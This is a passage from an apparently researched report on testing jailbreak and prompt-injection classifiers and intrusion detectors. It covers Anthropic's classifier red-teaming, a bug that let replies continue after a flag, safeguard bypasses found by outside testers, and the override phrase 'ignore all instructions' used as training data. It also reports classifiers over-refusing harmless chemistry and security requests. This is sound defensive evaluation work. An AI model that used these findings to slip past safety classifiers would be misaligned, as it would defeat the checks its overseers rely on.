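| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But the apparent improvement over the first system is based on very few flaws. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, and would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

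A footnote in the paper shows how much red-teaming results depend on who does the testing. The paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Refusals on real traffic

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. It counts every flagged exchange, including any real attacks, so the share of all traffic flagged by mistake cannot be higher. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, instead calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample with a different policy. In the table above, the researchers'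 own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the drop was closer to a third.

Either way, these rates are far lower than most measured on public datasets. The thresholds also transferred well. The researchers set the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set their detectors to flag 5% of one benign collection, and some flagged more than 10% of another. WildChat comes from real chatbot users, which may explain why thresholds set on it transferred better.

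Particular users can face a high rate even when the average over all traffic is low. The 2025 version aimed at chemical weapons flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier exam. It also blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations from WildChat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no comparable figures for its final system, though it notes that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. Because real attacks are so rare, most flagged exchanges could be harmless even at a rate of 0.05%.

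### What the tests add and what outsiders cannot check

Unlike a public test split, these tests let attackers respond to the actual classifier, measured the refusal rate on the traffic it was meant for, and had red-teamers attack the whole system, including the software around the classifier. They also exposed a software error that no dataset of labelled prompts would have revealed. One early report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was this error, which let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged its reply.

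The tests also measured whether an attacker obtained useful information, which is closer to the real concern than whether a prompt matches a label. But Sharma and colleagues found that the best attacks on the prototype often earned points for long or general answers that would have been less useful than their scores suggested.

Anthropic's success was on one narrow task, blocking detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it used capable language models and repeated rounds of testing. The results do not show that a general guard model, which must also judge insults, fraud and medical advice, could reach the same standard.

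Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat most of the measurements because they do not have the classifiers' weights, the full training data or the traffic used to measure refusal rates. Sharma and colleagues published the policy for chemical weapons but left out some details of the method for security reasons. Recall on real traffic cannot be calculated from Anthropic's published figures, because nobody has reported how many harmful exchanges were among the 99.95% that the final system let through.

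Independent testers can still attack the systems. Several outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, have red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers. In wider tests of AI companies' safeguards, the institute found some way to bypass every system, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, Computer Weekly reports.

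## Tests that expose the problem and attempts to repair it

Few developers can pay hundreds of people to attack a classifier, but cheaper tests on existing data would expose many of the weaknesses described so far. Researchers often skip them. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper.

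In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, researchers trained or tuned a system with information that would not be available in practice. Laboratory-only testing, unsuitable performance measures and failure to consider attacks on the system itself each affected more than half of the papers. The reviewers often could not tell whether a system relied on accidental clues, because its developers had not tried to explain its decisions. All 49 authors who answered a survey agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the ten mistakes.

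### A procedure in seven steps

The following steps combine advice from Arp and colleagues, Flood and others:

1. Remove near-duplicates, and keep all variants of one prompt or attack on the same side of the split. Otherwise a detector can do well by memorising.
2. Run a trivial baseline, such as a word count or a cut-off on one flow column. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the test is too easy to justify a complex model.
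3. Train a classifier to predict which dataset each item came from. If this works and most datasets contain only one class, the detector may be recognising sources.
4. Hold out whole sources, then attack families, then later dates. Held-out sources expose reliance on artefacts, held-out families expose failure on new kinds of attack, and later dates expose decline over time.
5. Fix the threshold before testing. A threshold chosen on the test data hides shifts in the scores.
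6. Measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, which may differ from the benign half of a test set.
7. Report each source and class separately, because an average can hide complete failure on one of them.

Suppose a developer trains a jailbreak classifier on ten public collections, eight of which contain only one class. The numbers in this example are invented. In each of steps 1 to 4, the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of the benign test prompts.

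| Test | Illustrative result | Conclusion so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99% recall | The classifier looks ready to use |
| 1. Variants kept together | 96% recall | It had memorised some attacks but still looks strong |
| 2. Word-count baseline | 93% recall for the baseline | Counting words is almost enough to pass this test |
| 3. Source prediction | Correct for 95% of prompts | The classifier may be recognising collections |
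| 4a. New sources | 74% recall | It does much worse on unfamiliar collections |
| 4b. New attack families as well | 61% recall | New kinds of attack are harder still |
| 4c. Later dates as well | 58% recall | Age adds little to the loss |
| 5. Threshold fixed in advance | 70% recall, 4% FPR | The 1% FPR depended on knowing the test labels |
| 6. Ordinary traffic | 2.5% of harmless conversations flagged | It cannot block prompts without human review |
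| 7. Separate results, at a stricter threshold | 75%, 14% and 1% recall on three attack families | It mostly detects one kind of jailbreak |

The stricter threshold in the last row is a response to step 6. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations contained a jailbreak, the classifier would catch 70 of them and raise about 2,500 false alarms, so its precision would be 3%. The developer therefore uses a separate sample of traffic to raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Precision rises to 23%, but recall falls to 30%.

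Step 7 shows that this 30% is an average of 75% for role-play, 14% for requests written in code and 1% for adversarial strings. The classifier also wrongly flags 4% of conversations about computer security, which make up 1% of the traffic but 40% of all false alarms. It is therefore a partial filter for role-play rather than a general jailbreak detector, and it is most likely to interrupt security professionals.

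The same steps can also reduce doubts about a detector. If recall had stayed at 95% on new sources, the developer would have had much less reason to worry about the result of step 3.

### A one-number rule against a neural network

Arp and colleagues use Kitsune, an anomaly detector for networks of connected devices, to show the value of a baseline. Kitsune computes 115 statistics for each packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to another network that makes the decision. Its developers had tested it on a two-hour recording of the Mirai botnet spreading among three computers and nine other devices.

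The baseline used only the packet count in a ten-second window. It computed the quartiles of this count in clean traffic and flagged any window whose count was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The attack begins after 74 minutes, and the packet rate then changes so much that simply counting packets reveals it. Benign activity also appears to stop then, which may be a fault in the recording. Arp and colleagues' result shows only that this recording cannot justify Kitsune's complexity. They do not claim that packet counts would detect Mirai on a real network, where the infection would probably be a tiny share of the traffic.

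Flood recommends a similar check for each attack in a dataset, using a random forest trained on one column at a time. In CIC-IDS2017, the best single column gave an F1 of at least 0.98 for eight of the 12 attacks large enough to test. Flood advises researchers to explain how an important column relates to the attack, and to consider discarding the column if they cannot.

### When the two classes come from different places

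Arp and colleagues also tested two detectors of malicious Android apps on two datasets. The first combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The second used the same benign apps, but its malicious apps also came from Google Play. Recall fell from 96% on the first dataset to 85% on the second for one detector, and from 88% to 73% for the other. Accuracy differed by less than three percentage points.

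The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, so at least part of the score came from recognising the store. Many prompt collections also take attacks from one source and benign text from another. Arp and colleagues advise against mixing data from incompatible sources.

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, see more value in mixing data from different networks. They argue that normal traffic varies too much between networks to be reused, but that attacks behave much the same everywhere, so a company could combine its own benign traffic with attacks recorded elsewhere. Their framework, XeNIDS, converts datasets to a common format, separates the benign flows from each attack, and recombines them. Varying the network and type of attack in training and testing gives ten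 kinds of test, of which most earlier studies used only two.

The results for CTU-13, a dataset whose only attacks are botnets, show both the appeal and the danger of this approach. Detectors trained on CTU-13 had an average F1 of 0.38 on denial-of-service attacks from other networks, even though the researchers used labelled examples to pick the best detector for each attack. When they trained new detectors on CTU-13's benign traffic and the attacks from those other networks, the F1 rose to 0.999.

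But all the denial-of-service flows came from other networks, so a detector could reach 0.999 by telling the networks apart. Apruzzese and colleagues recognise this risk. To check for it, they combined one botnet's traffic with benign traffic from each of four networks and compared which columns mattered in the resulting detectors. The importance of most columns differed between detectors, so the researchers could not rule out artefacts. They say the owner of a network should settle the question by running the botnet on that network.

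Attacks also probably don't behave the same everywhere. In CIC-IDS2017, for example, the size of the victim's web page almost completely identified the denial-of-service flows. Developers of prompt classifiers can avoid some of these problems more easily, because they can write matched harmless prompts or put known attacks into the same format as their own benign text.

### Deciding what counts as new

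Researchers often say that machine learning can detect new attacks without saying what would make an attack new. Flood recommends defining "new" before the test and never training and testing on the same attack from the same dataset. For an attack that overwhelms a server with web requests, the new element could be the attacker's bandwidth or the size of the page. Flood generated this kind of attack under 60 combinations of the two, while CIC-IDS2017 contains one combination.

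Flood also recommends changing features that an attacker controls and measuring how quickly the score falls. On an older dataset, a random forest detected web password guessing almost perfectly, mainly from the number of bytes sent in each direction. Small changes to those numbers sharply reduced its F1, although the attack would still have worked. Flood interprets this as a sign of a shortcut, but it could also mean that the attack is easy to disguise, which would matter just as much to someone relying on the detector.

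For prompts, the equivalent choices include a new disguise, a new request in a familiar disguise, and a new language. Developers should test these separately, since a classifier that handles new requests well may still fail on new disguises.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

A detector that screens every request to a chatbot needs an extremely low false-positive rate. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) therefore compared prompt-injection detectors by their recall at false-positive rates from 1% down to 0.05%. They trained their own detector, also called PromptShield, on different datasets from those in the test, and with different phrases for introducing an injection, such as "ignore all instructions".

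| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Protect AI (second version) | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, small model | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard but lower recall at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, Prompt Guard had the higher recall, so a developer has to compare detectors at the FPR they intend to use. Jacob and colleagues measured a recall of 12.8% for Prompt Guard at an FPR of 1%, while Meta had reported 71% on its own test. Different definitions of a detection may explain some of this gap, since Jacob and colleagues counted only Prompt Guard's "jailbreak" label, after consulting its developers.

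PromptShield had two advantages over the other detectors. Its training attacks used the same four templates as many of the test attacks, although with different wording, so the test held out sources but not attack families. Its larger version also used a much bigger model. Model size cannot explain the whole lead, because the small version used the same base model as InjecGuard and still caught about twice as many attacks at an FPR of 1%.

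Jacob and colleagues set every threshold on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The table therefore shows what each detector could achieve with an ideal threshold. An operator would have to choose a threshold without the test labels, and could get more false alarms or lower recall.

A further experiment shows why ordinary chatbot traffic needs its own test. The researchers set thresholds that flagged 0.05% of harmless requests from applications, such as a request to summarise a document. At those thresholds, PromptShield flagged 0.06% of ordinary chatbot prompts, but a version trained without chat data flagged 0.32%. Both rates may be higher in real use, because the researchers had removed any test conversation that a moderation tool scored as even slightly toxic.

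Long documents can cause similar problems. *PIShield* (2025) reports false-positive rates separately for each benign dataset, and several of the detectors it compares have extremely high rates on datasets of long text. A company that wants to screen reports or contracts could miss this if it saw only an average dominated by short prompts.

### Removing features that do not transfer

If shortcuts cause the failures, removing the features that carry them should help. Kılıç and Şengül (2026) tried this in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, with detectors trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to each prediction, and kept the features with the largest average contributions. The detectors assigned each flow to one of eight classes, seven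 of them attacks.

| Detector and columns | Accuracy on 2018 data | Macro-F1 on 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all 80 | about 83% | 0.127 |
| Random forest, top 20 | – | 0.166 |
| Random forest, top 20 without ports | 85% | 0.208 |
| XGBoost, all 80 | about 83% | 0.119 |
| XGBoost, reduced sets | – | 0.114–0.119 |

The best result is a relative improvement of 63%, but the detector is still very poor. Within the 2017 data, both detectors were more than 99.9% accurate. If 83% of the 2018 flows were benign, a detector that labeled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 83% and a macro-F1 of 0.11. XGBoost hardly beat such a detector with any set of columns.

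Even the random forest's modest gain may be overstated. It comes from the best of six sets of columns, as judged on the 2018 labels, and all the results use one random seed. The method is also limited because SHAP identifies the columns that a detector relies on in its training data, so a shortcut can easily rank near the top, as the port numbers did here. Someone still has to decide which of the important columns will mean the same thing on another network.

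Atif and Ali's larger gain from removing columns also depended on labelled data from the new network. When Fomin removed suspected shortcut features, the results for prompts barely changed.

### Training a detector to obey written rules

Flood tried a different repair, adding knowledge about attacks that was missing from the training data. An expert writes rules that the detector must obey for every flow of a certain kind. For example, the detector must classify a normal web connection at an ordinary pace as benign, and connections repeated in very quick succession as malicious.

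During training, an algorithm searches for artificial flows that a rule covers but the detector misclassifies, and adds them to the training data. After training, a verifier program either proves that the detector obeys the rule for every flow the rule covers or produces a counterexample. The detector was a small neural network. Its inputs were the sizes, timing, directions and flags of a connection's first packets, the protocol, and the time since the last connection between the same two machines.

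Flood trained it on denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on other attacks, with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows. Some of the test attacks were newly generated under varied network conditions. The table gives F1:

| Test attacks | Ordinary training | Training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service, newly generated | 0.56 | 0.95 |
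| SSH password guessing, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FTP password guessing, newly generated | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Flood describes the improvement on denial of service as "over 35%", meaning 35 to 39 percentage points. The starting point was very low compared with the F1 of 0.67 that flagging every flow would have given. LUCID, the more complex detector of denial-of-service attacks, scored 0.54 and 0.55 on the first two tests.

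The rules seem to have caused most of the gain. Flood also trained a detector to resist small changes to each training example, without any rules about attacks, and its F1 on new data was only 0.58. The rule-trained detector probably recognised password guessing because guesses, like the requests in a flooding attack, follow each other quickly.

This is the strongest repair described here, but the final scores may still be too low for practical use. If precision and recall were both 0.91 on the balanced data, the FPR would be about 9%. With one attack per 1,000 flows, only about 1% of alarms would correspond to real attacks. The benign traffic also made the test easier, because it came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whose makers generated benign traffic in much the same way as in 2017. A network where legitimate programs contact a server many times a second could produce far more false alarms.

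The method also takes considerable expert work. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds of correction before the verifier could prove them. Flood limited the denial-of-service rules to four patterns of packet direction to keep the calculations manageable. These patterns covered about 60% of the malicious training flows, and the proofs don't cover the rest. In the password-guessing experiment, accuracy on the training data fell from above 99% to between 88% and 96%, so a researcher who looked only at CIC-IDS2017 scores would probably have preferred the detector that failed elsewhere.

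Similar rules would be hard to write for jailbreaks. An expert can define a rapid series of connections with a few numbers, but no simple range of activations corresponds to a harmful request inside a role-play. Anthropic's written policy also adds expert knowledge, but without proof of how the classifier will behave.

### What the procedure costs

With ten sources, five attack families and one cut-off date, step 4 requires up to 16 extra training runs. This takes minutes for a linear probe but could be expensive for a large guard model. A developer could do them all on a smaller model first, then repeat only the most informative tests on the large one.

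Human review may take more time. In the invented example, 100,000 conversations produced about 2,500 flags at step 6, and reading them at two minutes each would take 83 hours. Reviewing a random sample of the flags would be faster and usually sufficient. If attacks are rare, the developer can estimate the FPR without labeling the unflagged conversations.

Measuring a low false-positive rate (FPR) also requires many benign prompts. At a true FPR of 0.1%, a detector would flag about 10 of 10,000 benign prompts, but the count could easily be 5 or 17 by chance. A test with no false alarms on 1,000 benign prompts would still be compatible with an FPR of 0.3%.

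Reusing a held-out dataset gradually makes its scores less reliable. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a classifier, and their held-out scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best version will score nearly four points above the average. Arp and colleagues advise storing the final test data separately from the start, and adding newer data once everyone in the field is familiar with a public dataset.

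### Public datasets as a substitute for real use

*Fixing the Foundations* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2023) ranks three ways to test an intrusion detector. Testing within one dataset is the weakest, testing on a second dataset is better, and testing on real traffic is ideal but difficult because of privacy. A held-out public dataset is therefore a substitute for real traffic, and results on it can overstate or understate how well the detector would perform in use.

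A test that withholds everything from the new source can be too harsh, because a company may be able to train on its own traffic and retrain regularly. PromptShield made far fewer false alarms on chat after training on chat from another collection, and examples from the company's own users might help even more. A withheld public collection may also define harm differently, or be the only source of some attack that any sensible developer would include in the final training data.

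A held-out dataset can be too lenient a test because public collections can share prompts and artefacts. Their benign prompts are also often cleaner than real ones, and their attacks do not adapt to the detector.

Arp and colleagues recommend trying a system in its real setting where ethics and privacy allow. A company could let a new classifier score live traffic without blocking anything, then review what it would have flagged. This would measure false alarms on the company's own users but not recall, so the company would still need test attacks from sources the classifier had not trained on.
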